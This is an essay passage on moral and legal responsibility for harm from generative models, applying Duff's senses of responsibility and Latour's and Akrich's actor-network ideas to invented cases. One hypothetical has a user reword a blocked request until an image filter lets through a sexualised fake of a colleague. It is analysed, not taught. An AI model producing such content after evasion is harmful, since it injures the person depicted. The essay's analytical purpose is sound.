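# Who answers for harm from generative models: delegated agency and the responsibility gap

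## What does it mean to answer for what a model produces?

A generative model is a trained system that produces text, images, code or actions in response to input. People use these models to draft letters, edit photographs, write software and sort job applications, often through a product that one company has built around another company's model. Sometimes the output harms someone, as when a fake photograph humiliates the person in it or a low score keeps a qualified applicant out of a job. The person harmed wants to know who answers for it. That question is hard because many people and firms contribute to any single output, and because "responsible" has several meanings, so someone can be responsible in one sense but not in another.

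### From raw data to a published output

To build a generative model, developers and hired data workers first collect text, pictures and audio from across the internet, then clean and filter them (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Filtering can remove duplicates, private information and some harmful material. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) points out that a data host, which stores the original material, can make it available without knowing that it belongs to anyone's dataset.

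Developers then train the model on billions or trillions of examples, using a procedure that adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The patterns the model learns follow from the data and training goal the developers choose, but the developers don't specify each pattern themselves.

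The result is a raw "base model", which developers then tune. They train it further on selected examples, or they reward outputs that human raters prefer and penalise those they dislike. They alternate tuning with testing until the results meet their specifications. They also add safeguards around the tuned model, such as a filter that detects and blocks harmful requests or outputs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, so many firms license a model instead. Some send requests to a model on the developer's servers, while others download the model and run it themselves. A licensee may also tune the model further. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of two firms that tuned OpenAI's models on their own legal data. The original developer often supplies the computing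 power for this tuning and earns money from it, so it stays involved after licensing the model.

The licensee then builds a product. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) use a customer-service chatbot as an example. One organisation provides the model, another hosts it, a third adds safety filters and company information, and the customer's use personalises it.

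Building the product includes writing standing instructions, usually called a system prompt, which the model receives along with whatever the user types. They can set a role, a format, a list of forbidden topics or the rules for using other software. These instructions come in layers. In an example from *Position is Power* (2025), the developer's instructions tell the model to act as a helpful assistant and the licensee's tell it to provide healthy recipes. The developer's layer takes precedence over the licensee's, and both take precedence over the user's request. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) notes that users cannot inspect or change the layers above their own. Most providers keep the text confidential, according to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), and they can rewrite it at short notice, often to fix a newly discovered problem.

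The user then types a request, or "prompt". The model produces an output, and the user reads, edits, sends, posts or acts on it. If the model runs as an agent, meaning it can use other software to pursue a goal, it may make a payment or send a message without anyone looking at the output first.

Most of the parties involved fall into four roles. The developer trains the model, the deployer offers it in a product, the user gives it instructions, and the affected person suffers the harm. One company can hold several roles, as *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes. For example, a firm that runs a chatbot on its own model is both developer and deployer. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use the first three names in the same way, but they warn that the European Union's AI Act uses "provider" for the developer and "deployer" for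 the organisation they call the user.

Knowledge is spread about as unevenly along this chain as control. Reed and colleagues write that developers know their models' limitations and typical failures but don't know how customers will use the models. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where the harm occurs, and are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. Users know best what they want the output for, but may never hear of weaknesses that someone further up the chain has already found. Commercial secrecy accounts for some of this ignorance. In other cases nobody knows about the risk, because it comes from two components interacting and appears only in use.

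Neumann and Singh describe how that could happen in a support chatbot for a company's staff. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the case as a mental-health crisis, and a model writes a response to the crisis. A passing complaint becomes a formal report to the employer, though it is not obvious that any one component malfunctioned.

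### Five senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several meanings of "responsibility" in the 1960s, and most later lists descend from his. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses four senses. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, reproduced in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), has five, including responsibility as a virtue, and Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* has six. For harm from generative models, the most useful distinction is between owing an explanation and deserving blame, since a company may well owe an explanation without deserving blame.

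A case in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (Duff, 2009) shows the difference. You come home to find your parked car badly damaged. A driver tells you they steered into it on purpose, because a small boy had run into the road and there was no other way to miss him.

| Sense | What it means | Does it apply to the driver? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Having contributed to the harm | Yes. The driver steered into the car. |
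| Answerability | Being open to a justified demand for reasons | Yes. You may expect an explanation, and may complain if the driver shrugs and walks off. |
| Blameworthiness | Deserving blame for the harm | No. Sparing the boy was a good enough reason. |
| Liability | A legal duty to compensate or be penalised | That depends on whether the law in question requires fault. |
| Forward-looking responsibility | A duty to see that something is done or prevented from now on | Yes, in a small way. The driver should make sure the wreck endangers nobody. |

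Small changes to the facts change the answers. If the driver swerved to avoid a snail, you may blame them after all. If the steering failed, the driver could not have avoided your car at that moment, but you may still blame them for neglecting to maintain the steering. If the driver lost consciousness in a fit that nobody could have foreseen, on Duff's view they were not involved as an agent and have nothing to justify or excuse.

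Duff also holds that in moral life people must answer even for harm they cause by faultless accident. They are presumed to be to blame until they give reasons that show otherwise. Some criminal statutes work similarly. Under Britain's Food Safety Act 1990, a shopkeeper who has sold unsafe food escapes conviction by proving that they took all reasonable precautions, and the prosecution need not prove that they were careless.

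Causal responsibility is the easiest of the five to acquire. Porter and colleagues suggest a test that lawyers call NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set). A condition counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were together enough to produce the harm, and would not have been enough without it. By that test a harmful output has many causes, including the training data, the tuning, the gap in the filter and the prompt. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary but not sufficient for either moral responsibility or legal liability.

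Someone can also be liable without being to blame. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for damage from a defective product even if no one proves carelessness. An employer can owe compensation for an employee's wrong.

Forward-looking responsibility does not require past harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "prospective" and gives the responsibilities of a particular role as an example. A lifeguard has such a duty before anyone is in difficulty. Forward-looking responsibility also has limits, because it is a bad idea to assign people duties they cannot perform. Porter and colleagues give the example of expecting a person to take over instantly from a self-driving car.

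### The control and knowledge conditions

Blame is the most demanding of the five senses. Philosophers usually set two conditions for it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) presents as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The control condition requires that the agent could have acted otherwise in the relevant way, and the knowledge condition requires that the agent knew, or should have known, what was at stake. Duff illustrates both with a guest who knocks over a valuable vase. Although the guest helped to cause the breakage, they are not to blame if a running child shoved them into the vase, which removes control, or if the owner had just put it behind a door where nobody would expect it, which removes knowledge.

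Philosophers dispute the limits of both conditions. On control, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Responsibility* recounts a case that Harry Frankfurt devised in 1969. Jones decides to do something and does it. Unknown to Jones, another man, Black, would have interfered with his deliberations if he had shown any sign of deciding differently. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible, because he acted on his own reasons and Black never stepped in. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza conclude that responsibility depends on whether the action came from the agent's own capacity to respond to reasons. This dispute probably makes little difference to a technology company, which could nearly always have trained, licensed or filtered its model differently. It is harder to determine whether doing so would have prevented the harm.

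The disputes about knowledge matter more. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's running example, John presses a button that he takes to be a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John's ignorance would seem to excuse him if he had not ignored a conspicuous warning sign above the button. Most philosophers hold that ignorance does not fully excuse a person who is to blame for being ignorant. They disagree about how much John had to foresee. Some require that he foresaw exactly the kind of injury that occurred, while others think it enough that he expected someone to get hurt. The developer of a widely used image model knows nothing about any particular victim but can be fairly sure that there will be victims, so its blameworthiness may depend on which of these views is right.

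Philosophers known as attributionists would loosen both conditions. They think an agent is responsible for conduct if it reflects the agent's own judgements about what matters. This view makes it easier to assign blame, but critics reply that blame of this kind is too close to merely thinking badly of someone.

### Two examples

Two invented cases put the chain and the five senses together.

Example A is a case of misuse. A company trains an image model and licenses it to a second company, which offers a photo-editing app with a filter against sexual content. A user uploads a holiday photograph of a colleague, who has never opened the app, and asks for a nude version. The filter blocks the request, but the user rewords it, gets a realistic sexualised fake, and posts it in a group chat at work.

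In example B, nobody means any harm. A developer trains a language model. A software firm licenses it, writes standing instructions for it to score job applicants for suitability, and sells the product to employers as a recruiter's assistant. A recruiter pastes in the applications and interviews the people with the highest scores. The assistant gives lower scores to applicants whose names are common in one ethnic minority, even when their qualifications match everyone else's. The developer had tried to reduce bias when tuning the model, the software firm's instructions do not mention names, and the recruiter sees only the scores. The rejected applicants may never learn that a model scored them.

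In example A, one person, the user, clearly meets both conditions for blame, because they knew what the picture was and could have left the photograph alone. The developer and the app company also helped cause the picture, and the colleague can reasonably ask each of them why the app was able to make it. In example B, every participant helped cause the applicants to lose their interviews, but each has an excuse that sounds fair on its own. The developer did not know about the recruiting product, the software firm did not know about the pattern, and the recruiter could not see how the assistant arrived at a score.

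Writers on generative models disagree about how worrying this is. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, divide responsibility among developers, institutions, users and societies, and deny that this dilutes it. Their example is a user who asks a model to "demonstrate" that a medical treatment works, then presents the answer as a neutral summary of the evidence. The user framed the task deceptively, the developer built a model that went along with the framing, and the institution had no procedure for checking the result, so each is answerable for a specific failing. The argument is persuasive for a case like this, with several identifiable failings, but less so for example B, where the failings are harder to find. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, is more guarded and writes that the technology "redistributes and sometimes obscures" responsibility.

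Some philosophers go further and argue that learning machines open a responsibility gap, in which someone seems to be needed to answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Sociologists who use actor-network theory start instead from the tasks that people delegate to things, and their method should at least produce a record of who delegated what to whom. In that record, the developer, the deployer, the user and perhaps the model would each have a part in what happened to the colleague and to the applicants. The remaining question is whether those parts together account for all the responsibility for the harm.

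## What does it mean to delegate a task to a thing?

To delegate a task is to give it to someone or something else to do in the delegator's absence, as a manager does with an assistant. Actor-network theorists, who belong to a school of sociology that explains events by tracing the people and things that bring them about, argue that people also delegate to objects all the time and seldom notice. Bruno Latour, one of the school's founders, explains how this works by going through the parts of a door in Paris in *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992).

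On a freezing day in February, the automatic closer was broken on the door to the offices of a group of historians of science. Somebody had put up a notice that read "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed". In French, a *groom* is a bellboy and also a mechanical door-closer.

### From a wall to a hydraulic closer

A wall keeps out cold and noise, but people need to get through it. Without a door, they would have to knock a hole in the wall every time and then brick it up. A hinged door reduces this work to a gentle push. Latour suggests drawing two columns, one for the work people would have to do if there were no hinge and one for the work they do now. The difference between the columns is what the carpenter has delegated to the hinge. We can find out what any object does in the same way, by imagining what other people or things would have to do if it weren't there.

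Even with a hinge, people walk through and forget to close the door. The historians could try to train every visitor, or they could hire a porter and train only him. By Latour's test, the porter is a poor bargain. He saves each visitor very little effort, but somebody has to pay him and make sure he stays at his post, and the door stays open if he falls asleep.

The porter also has to do his job afresh every day, and two reliable months do not guarantee that he will be reliable tomorrow, whereas the hinge needs only a little oil once a carpenter has fitted it. The hinge's production, installation and maintenance are easy to tell apart, but Latour says there is little or no difference between training a porter and keeping him in operation.

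A strong spring can replace the porter, who might fall asleep, but it slams the door. People who work in the building learn to go through quickly and not to follow anyone too closely, while visitors who don't know this get bloody noses. A weak spring would spare their noses but wouldn't shut the door. Latour uses the word "prescription" for what a thing requires, allows or forbids its users to do, and a cruder mechanism requires more skill of them.

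Latour's favourite device is the hydraulic door closer. Its piston stores some of the energy of whoever pushes the door open, then releases it slowly, so that the door closes firmly without hitting anyone. But opening the door now takes the strength of an able-bodied person, and Latour's little nephews and his grandmother could not get in without help. Unless the door can be kept open, it also obstructs furniture removers and anyone else with their hands full, who, he adds, usually have working-class or lower-middle-class jobs.

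The door closer therefore discriminates against frail visitors, although its engineers wanted only to keep the heat in and protect people's noses. Nobody stands at the door deciding whom to admit, so the grandmother has nobody to argue with. But whoever chose how hard the door would be to push could have prevented this. The U.S. Access Board's *Entrances, Doors, and Gates* requires closers on accessible routes to take at least five seconds to bring a door from 90 degrees to 12, and doors to open with no more than five pounds of force. Once such a rule exists, a builder can hardly claim that the needs of frail visitors were unforeseeable. The limit on force does not apply to exterior hinged doors, however, so a heavy front door could still keep the grandmother out.

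### Handing over a duty

A door-closer saves people effort, but people can also use things to enforce duties. In Latour's *Pandora's Hope* (1999), a university wants drivers to slow down on campus. Its engineers build a speed bump instead of putting up signs that would appeal to drivers' concern for students. Drivers who might have slowed down to avoid endangering students now do so to protect their cars' suspension, but to the university's chancellor the result looks the same. The engineers have delegated to the bump a job that would otherwise need a police officer, and it works day and night without them.

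Latour's other example is his own car, in which a light flashes and an alarm sounds until he fastens his seat belt. One morning he decided to break the law and drive without it, but he gave in after twenty seconds of the alarm. He could instead have buckled up out of habit before the alarm began, or an engineer could have wired the belt to the ignition so that the car wouldn't start without it. A police officer would see a belted driver in all three cases. Latour asks whether the morality is in the driver or the car, and credits his good behaviour to himself, the car, the engineers and the police together. He concludes that people have delegated not only force to things but also "values, duties, and ethics".

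That conclusion goes too far if it means that the driver no longer has a duty to slow down. The engineers delegated only the enforcement of that duty to the speed bump. A driver who takes the bump at full speed and hits a student is as much to blame as if the bump had not been there. Delegating enforcement to a thing also changes how it works. A police officer can wave an ambulance through, but a speed bump slows it down like any other vehicle.

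Latour later withdrew part of the claim. In *Morality and Technology* (Latour, 2002), he admits that he had exaggerated somewhat about the safety belt, out of irritation with sociologists who ignored technology. He accepts that describing objects in words such as "duty" and "authorisation" does not give them an obvious moral dignity of their own. He also denies that a speed bump is simply a policeman made of concrete. Nobody knows in advance exactly what a bump will do, he writes, and towns that install them for an innocent purpose can end up with disputes before France's Council of State, or with people in hospital. This limits his earlier test, because imagining a substitute shows what work a thing saves but can miss effects that no substitute would have had.

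The same essay describes a desk with three drawers. Latour can open one only if the other two are completely shut, and he has obeyed this rule about twenty times a day for ten years without knowing why. The designer has disappeared and the manufacturer went bankrupt long ago. Anything people delegate to a durable object can outlast everyone who could explain it, and the object then continues to constrain its users although nobody is left to answer for the constraints.

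### The assumed user and the real user

Designers cannot avoid making assumptions about the people who will use what they make. In a chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), Madeleine Akrich, a colleague of Latour's, argues that designers imagine users with particular skills, tastes and motives, and build that picture into the object. Inscription means that makers build their aims, and their assumptions about users, into a thing. Akrich calls the result a script because, like a film script, it sets out who is supposed to act, where, and how. One of her examples is a two-handled hoe from Angola, whose shape suits a woman working with a child on her back.

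The script is harder to read in a more complicated object. Akrich followed a solar lighting kit, made up of a panel, a battery and a lamp, from France to Africa. A government agency had promoted it to bring light to poorer countries and to help French solar-cell makers find a market. She saw nothing remarkable about its plugs or batteries in Paris, but in Africa she found people struggling with them. The wires had a fixed length and non-standard plugs, so the kit did not fit rooms of different sizes. Shops outside the capital did not stock the right batteries or tubes. The only switch was on the lamp itself, usually out of reach. The contractor who installed the kits forbade owners to call a local electrician and promised to visit twice a year.

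Each of these choices had a sensible reason. Longer wires would have reduced the kit's performance, and the odd plugs and sealed batteries stopped people from tampering with it and damaging it. The designers' clients were the agency donating the kits and the governments receiving them, so their priority was a kit that would work everywhere. They imagined a user who would leave it alone. As a result, the kit shut out many of the people it was meant for, along with the electricians and shopkeepers who might have kept it running. Akrich says that no one explicitly sought this exclusion. Her account is more useful than Latour's door example for working out who should answer, because she can trace each obstacle to a decision, and each decision to the people the designers were trying to satisfy.

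Users do not have to behave as designers assume. In French Polynesia, designers fitted solar systems with a regulator that cut off the current when the battery ran low. Customers who lost power in the middle of a television programme telephoned the electrician. The electrician got tired of evening call-outs and wired a fused circuit around the regulator, so that people could restore the current themselves and wait until morning for a visit.

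The United States tried Latour's imagined ignition lock nationally, as the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) recounts. Cars already had a buzzer and a warning light, but drivers had learned to silence them by knotting the belt or by fastening it and tucking it behind the seat. From August 1973 the federal safety agency therefore required new cars to have an interlock, which let the engine start only if the driver sat down and then pulled out or latched the belt. A survey in 19 cities found drivers wearing belts in about 67 per cent of 1974 cars, which had the interlock, and about 28 per cent of 1973 cars, which had only the buzzer and light. A separate study found rates of 59 and 28 per cent. But the effect faded as many drivers disconnected the interlock or found ways round it, and Congress soon prohibited the agency from requiring it.

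Defying a thing's design can even leave people worse off than if the thing had never existed. Latour describes a Berlin key that a tenant can pull out of the front door only after locking it, which forces forgetful tenants to lock up behind them. But a tenant who turns the key while the door is still open leaves the bolt sticking out, so the door cannot close.

When the real user and the assumed user differ, people disagree about who is at fault. The makers of the lighting kit blamed its failure on misuse, while those who spoke for the users said the makers had conceived it badly. Akrich writes that technical objects contain a "geography of responsibilities". By deciding what a device will do and what its users must do, a designer also influences whom people blame when something goes wrong.

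That influence can favour one side. In the Ivory Coast, the electricity company compared the power it sent out with the power its meters recorded, and could treat a shortfall as evidence of illegal connections, corrupt employees or trafficking in meters. Customers had no comparable tool for accusing the company. Some meters were defective and would stop counting when someone tapped the casing, and the company told its staff to replace these without penalising the owners. The company decided whether to blame the meter or the customer. Anyone who traces a harm back through a technical system should ask who built its records and what they leave out.

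### When the delegate is a generative model

Much of this carries over to generative models. Latour's test is easy to apply to example B, where a recruiter uses an assistant to score job applicants. Without the assistant, the recruiter would have to read and compare all the applications, so that is the work the recruiter has delegated. Example A, the fake nude picture of a colleague, is less straightforward. Without the model, the user would have needed a skilled retoucher willing to do the job, and would quite possibly have given up. If we used the test to count only the work saved, we would miss that the model made it easy to do something that might otherwise not have happened.

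Inscription changes more. A designer could tell Akrich why the lighting kit had odd plugs, but there may be no one who can explain in the same way why the recruiting assistant gives lower scores to certain names. The developer's and the software firm's choices still carry aims and assumptions about users, so inscription does take place. But the model learned the pattern about names, which nobody installed as a separate part. Much of it may come from the people who wrote the training text, who were not designing anything. Tracing the model back to its makers will reveal decisions that allowed the pattern to form, and perhaps a test that someone should have run, but it may not reveal anyone's reason for the pattern.

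The standing instructions seem to be an exception, since someone wrote that part of the script in ordinary words. But they are more like the notice on the door than the hinge. Latour describes engineers choosing between signs, which people can ignore, and things such as speed bumps, which are harder to ignore. An instruction not to produce sexual images is closer to a sign, except that it addresses a model. The model will usually comply, but it can still produce such images.

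A hinge also does much the same for everyone who pushes the door, whereas a model's output varies with the prompt, which makes the model more like the porter. Two months of good results do not guarantee that the next one will be good, and a model can fail on an unfamiliar request even though nothing in it has worn out. The stages that Latour could separate for the hinge overlap for a model, because a deployer can rewrite the standing instructions while people are using the product. An investigator therefore needs to know which instructions were in force at the time of a harm to establish what was delegated to the model.

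Users also delegate when they write a prompt. Someone pushing a door deals with a task that others have already given to the door closer, but a user adds a new task, which in example A was to undress a colleague in a photograph. The app company had installed a filter, so it had foreseen that some users would ask for such things, but it had not allowed for a user who kept rewording the request. Latour compares studying a mechanism without the behaviour it guards against to watching only half the court in a tennis match. To judge the filter, we would need to know which evasions the company had already seen and what it had done about them.

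Latour and Akrich are mostly concerned with people who use a thing or would like to. The grandmother at least knows the door won't open, and can complain. The colleague in example A and the applicants in example B may not know there is a model to complain about. A designer who thinks carefully about users can overlook these people entirely, and they can't easily reveal the mistake the way the owners of the lighting kits did.

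Finally, a model can itself delegate. Chains of delegation are not new. The door-closer combines hinges, a spring and a piston, and in the same volume as Akrich's chapter, Akrich and Latour describe any technical arrangement as a chain of people and things that may pass their abilities on to one another. But an engineer decided in advance what the spring would pass to the piston, while a model running as an agent can select other software as it works and write the instructions for a second model.

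Suppose the recruiter asks an agent for a shortlist. The agent asks another model to summarise the applications, keeping only what bears on "fit with the team". The summaries leave out several applicants' qualifications from abroad, and those applicants miss the shortlist. The recruiter delegated the shortlist, and the developer and the software firm supplied an agent that could pass on part of the job. None of them wrote the phrase "fit with the team", and perhaps none of them saw it. If somebody kept a log, it will show where the phrase came from. The applicants could then ask the software firm why it let the agent write such instructions unchecked, and ask the recruiter why nobody compared the summaries with the applications.

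## What does treating humans and things symmetrically say about responsibility?

Actor-network theorists follow a symmetry principle: they describe humans and things in the same vocabulary, without deciding beforehand which of them acts. A log of the recruiter's failed shortlist would do the same if it listed people, two models and a phrase in one column. Latour drew a conclusion from the principle that seems to bear directly on who answers for harm: "Responsibility for action must be shared among the various actants." An actant is anything, human or not, that makes a difference to a course of action. The image model in example A is an actant, so if Latour meant blame, the user who made the fake nude of a colleague could put some of the blame on the model.

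The symmetry rule began as advice to sociologists on how to explain beliefs, and the people who extended it to humans and things were still mainly interested in explanation. It was probably not meant to address responsibility.

### From beliefs to scallops

David Bloor, a sociologist at Edinburgh, set out the original symmetry rule in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). Scholars had tended to explain false beliefs by their holders' prejudices or interests, while treating true beliefs as if their truth were explanation enough. Bloor asked them to look for the same types of cause in both cases. *Symmetry, forced asymmetry, direct apprehension, and elective modernism* (Collins, 2014) illustrates the idea with bread and wine, which some Christians believe become flesh and blood during Mass and others do not. A sociologist who follows the rule will not explain one group's view by its upbringing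 and the other's by the facts. The rule keeps the question of who is right out of the explanation, without implying that both groups are right.

Michel Callon, a colleague of Latour and Akrich in Paris, thought that sociologists applied the rule to nature but not to society. In *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, Callon (1986) complains that they treat scientists' claims about nature as open to doubt but treat classes, norms and interests as settled facts, although sociologists have never agreed about those either. He therefore proposes "generalised symmetry", which requires an observer to describe the technical and social sides of a story in the same vocabulary. He also requires the observer not to judge what the participants say about nature or society, and not to assume a boundary between natural and social events.

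Callon tried out these rules on a case from the early 1970s, when scallops were disappearing off the coast of Brittany. The stock near Brest was almost gone, and St Brieuc Bay seemed likely to follow. Three researchers had seen growers in Japan hang netted collectors in the sea. Scallop larvae anchored themselves inside, safe from starfish, until the growers could sow them on the seabed. The researchers wanted to try this at St Brieuc, but the local scallop was a different species and nobody knew whether its larvae anchored at all.

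The researchers first had to persuade other people that they needed an answer too. The fishermen wanted a lasting income, and other scientists wanted to fill a gap in their knowledge. Callon describes the scallops in the same terms, as wanting to survive and therefore needing shelter. He writes that the researchers' longest and hardest negotiations were with the scallops. The researchers learned that larvae anchored better in the inner bay, where the tides were weaker, and that straw and broom made poor supports because they blocked the water's flow. About a hundred larvae eventually anchored, enough to convince the other scientists that the species anchors. Callon compares counting these larvae to counting votes, because in both a few individuals stand for a silent mass. The fishermen, too, took part only through their delegates. He calls the process "translation" because the researchers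 put into their own words what everyone else was and wanted, and so became their spokesmen.

Then the scallops and the fishermen stopped behaving as their spokesmen had promised. In the following years the collectors stayed empty. On Christmas Eve (in 1976, according to Taylor 2005), fishermen dredged up the young scallops the researchers had been raising in a protected part of the bay. Callon calls these events the "silent mutinies of scallops and fishermen".

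Treating the fishermen and the larvae symmetrically explains the project's failure well, because it failed for much the same reason on both sides. The researchers had relied on small groups that turned out not to represent the rest. But the symmetry leaves out nearly everything that matters for judging blame. The fishermen presumably knew why the scallops were there and could have stayed at home, whereas the larvae had agreed to nothing. Callon's own wording isn't symmetrical either. He writes that the fishermen took the scallops "shamelessly", a word he never uses of the larvae. To decide how much to blame the fishermen, we would want to know whether their delegates had any authority to commit them. Callon reports that the researchers hardly negotiated with the fishermen, which counts somewhat in the fishermen's favour.

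His interest in spokesmen is more useful for working out who should answer for harm. A company that tests a filter on a sample of prompts and then announces that the filter works is vouching for many requests it has never seen, much as the researchers vouched for a bay full of scallops. We can ask whoever vouched for a thing what grounds they had, whatever part we think the thing itself played.

### The gun and the gunman

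The sentence about sharing responsibility comes from *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, the chapter of *Pandora's Hope* that also contains the speed bump example. Latour begins with two slogans from the American gun control debate. People who want to restrict sales say that guns kill people. The National Rifle Association (NRA), which lobbies for gun owners, replies that guns don't kill people, people do. Latour calls the first slogan materialist, because it attributes the killing to the gun, and the second sociological, because it treats the gun as a neutral carrier of human will.

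He admits that these are caricatures. No supporter of gun control thinks a gun fires itself. They claim that someone who would otherwise only have been angry may become a criminal with a gun in his hand. The NRA has to grant that a gun makes killing quicker and easier, but it holds that the gun doesn't change the owner's character. So the two sides really disagree about whether a gun can change what its holder wants.

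In Latour's example, an angry man wants revenge but can't get it, perhaps because he isn't strong enough, so he gets a gun. The man and the gun now form a new actor, and Latour asks what goal it will pursue. The man may return to his original plan, in which case the gun was only a tool and the NRA is right, or the purpose built into the gun may take over, in which case the materialists are right. Latour thinks the pair more often acquires a new goal that matches neither of the original ones, as when a man who only wanted to injure someone wants to kill once he has a gun in his hand.

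Latour calls this composite actor a "citizen-gun" or "gun-citizen". He holds that the man is a different person with the gun in his hand, and that a gun pointed at someone screaming is no longer the same as a gun in a drawer. In his view, each slogan goes wrong by starting from what people or guns essentially are. He writes, "It is neither people nor guns that kill," just before the sentence about responsibility.

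The example is less tidy than Latour suggests. People build guns to kill, so the man's new wish looks much like the gun's original purpose, and a materialist could cite the case as support. Latour also offers no evidence of how often a weapon changes anyone's aims, which psychologists could test. Example A suits his argument better. Nobody designed the image model to undress colleagues, and the user may have opened the app only to make fun of someone. The user may then have decided to make a sexual fake while trying out what the app would do. But when the filter blocked the first request, the user had a chance to reconsider and reworded the prompt instead.

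Latour also says that there is no single correct way to divide the scene into actants, which matters more for responsibility than he lets on. He could replace the gunman with a class of unemployed loiterers or with unconscious motives. He could describe the gun as a spring and a firing pin acting on a cartridge, or as something that the gun lobby puts into the hands of unsuspecting children. These descriptions may all be accurate, but they direct a reader's attention to different people. The gun lobby is an organisation that could give reasons for what it did, whereas the description of the firing pin names nobody. Similarly, "the model assigned a lower score" and "the software firm sold a scoring tool that it had not tested for bias" could both describe example B. The symmetry principle permits either sentence, so an investigator cannot use it to choose between them.

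### Action as a property of an association

Latour claims that action never belongs to a single actor. When a chimpanzee sharpens a stick and uses it to get a banana that was out of reach, he insists on saying that the chimp plus the stick *reach* the banana, with a plural verb. He also objects to headlines such as "Man flies" and writes that "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies," because he thinks flying belongs to a whole association that includes airports, planes, launch pads and ticket counters.

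Latour can attribute an action to the whole Air Force and still allow for differences among its members. He accepts that we can call one actor the prime mover, but he says we still need a combination of forces "to explain the action". We can therefore say that a pilot bombed a village while agreeing that the pilot could not have done it without ground crew, fuel and a runway.

Most of the time nobody notices the other members. Latour's example is an overhead projector in a lecture. While it works, the audience pays it no attention, and it hardly counts as a thing at all. When it breaks down, repairers adjust a lens and tighten a bulb, and the projector turns out to consist of many parts, each with its own job and its own way of failing. Latour calls a working device like this a black box, meaning that people have stopped looking inside it because it does what they expect. They look inside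 again when it breaks down and stop once it is repaired. (Computer scientists use the phrase for a system whose workings nobody can read even if they try.)

Harm, like a breakdown, can lead people to open the black box. Once the fake picture appears in the group chat, the colleague has a reason to ask how the app made it, and the app company has a reason to check its logs and its filter. Example B is more troubling because nothing breaks down. The recruiting assistant keeps producing scores, the recruiter keeps filling vacancies, and the box stays shut. Somebody would have to open it deliberately, for instance by submitting identical applications under different names. Latour's account leaves this forward-looking responsibility unassigned.

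The projector's lens and bulb are black boxes too, and a repairer could open them in turn. Latour says that a philosophy of technology has "little use for arithmetic", because the same device can count as nothing, as one thing or as a hundred, depending on how badly things are going. If so, his word "shared" can hardly mean that each actant gets a portion of the blame, since nobody could work out the portions without first deciding how many actants there are.

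### Explaining an action and blaming someone for it

People can read the symmetry principle as a rule of method, a claim about what exists, or a claim about who deserves blame. Actor-network theorists have said things that support each reading.

Callon mostly treats the symmetry between humans and things as a rule of method. He says the choice of vocabulary is up to the observer, and that his own account of the scallops is no more and no less valid than one in other terms. *On recalling ANT* (Latour, 1999) likewise describes actor-network theory as "a method and not a theory", a crude way for sociologists to learn from the people they study without imposing categories on them.

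Latour gives another reason for such caution in *How Better to Register the Agency of Things* (Latour, 2024), where he distinguishes a performance from a competence. People testing an unfamiliar material can at first only record what it does, which is its performance. Later it becomes "hydrophilic cotton", a known substance, and anyone can predict that it will absorb water, which is its competence. This change over time matters for the knowledge condition for blame. Until someone has compared the recruiting assistant's scores across names, the pattern is only a performance, and hardly anyone can predict it. After a good audit, it is a known property of the product, and the software firm can no longer plead ignorance.

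But *On recalling ANT* also makes claims about what exists. Latour writes that actants get their subjectivity, intentionality and even morality from the networks they join, and that a person can gain or lose some of these by taking up a practice. On this view, the man with the gun really has changed, however a sociologist describes him.

Neither reading implies that things share blame with humans. Under a rule about vocabulary, an air-accident investigator may list both a cracked bolt and a tired mechanic as contributing factors without implying that the bolt was at fault. An observer who follows Callon's rule against judging the participants cannot say that the fishermen and the scallops were equally to blame. Callon's rule sets aside the question of who is an agent without making everything an agent in the sense that blame requires, just as Bloor's rule set aside the question of which beliefs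 were true without making them all true.

The claim about what exists comes closer, but it still needs the premise that whatever shares in an action also shares in the blame for it. Latour doesn't argue for that premise, and ordinary cases count against it. When a running child shoves a guest into a vase, the guest is part of the association that broke it but deserves no blame. Within the citizen-gun, only the man knows what a bullet does and can decide not to fire. Blaming the composite itself would also be awkward. By the time of the trial, the man and the gun have been separated, and if he was literally someone else while he held it, the court has nobody to convict. Latour avoids this result by saying that how much the gun changes its holder depends on the person's other associations.

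His claim can still affect blame indirectly, because it may change the relevant facts. If guns tend to turn a wish to injure into a wish to kill, a man who knows he has a temper has a reason not to carry one, and a shop that sells him one should perhaps have considered that risk too. The same goes for a developer who learns that an easy tool encourages users to try things they had not planned. In each case we blame a person for something they could foresee and control.

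The text around Latour's sentence favours an explanatory reading. He is answering who or what is responsible for a killing, in the sense in which we call storms and faulty wiring responsible, as causes. But he was not indifferent to morality. In the abstract of *On Technical Mediation* (Latour, 1994), the first version of the gun chapter, he presents techniques as a source of morality and politics and promises, half in jest, to raise the audience's moral standards. In *Morality and Technology*, he reports that sociologists, philosophers and moralists had reproached him for confusing the moral reasons that people owe one another with the way the parts of a machine work together. They had some reason to, since people who read a slogan about killing are likely to think about guilt.

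The political theorist Sharon Krause shows how one might agree with Latour that nobody acts alone and still hold people to account. In *Agency*, she rejects the common idea that agency consists of intentional choice and control, because people rarely have that much control over what their actions bring about. Yet she also says that politics needs agency as "a source of accountable activity".

### Objections from other sociologists

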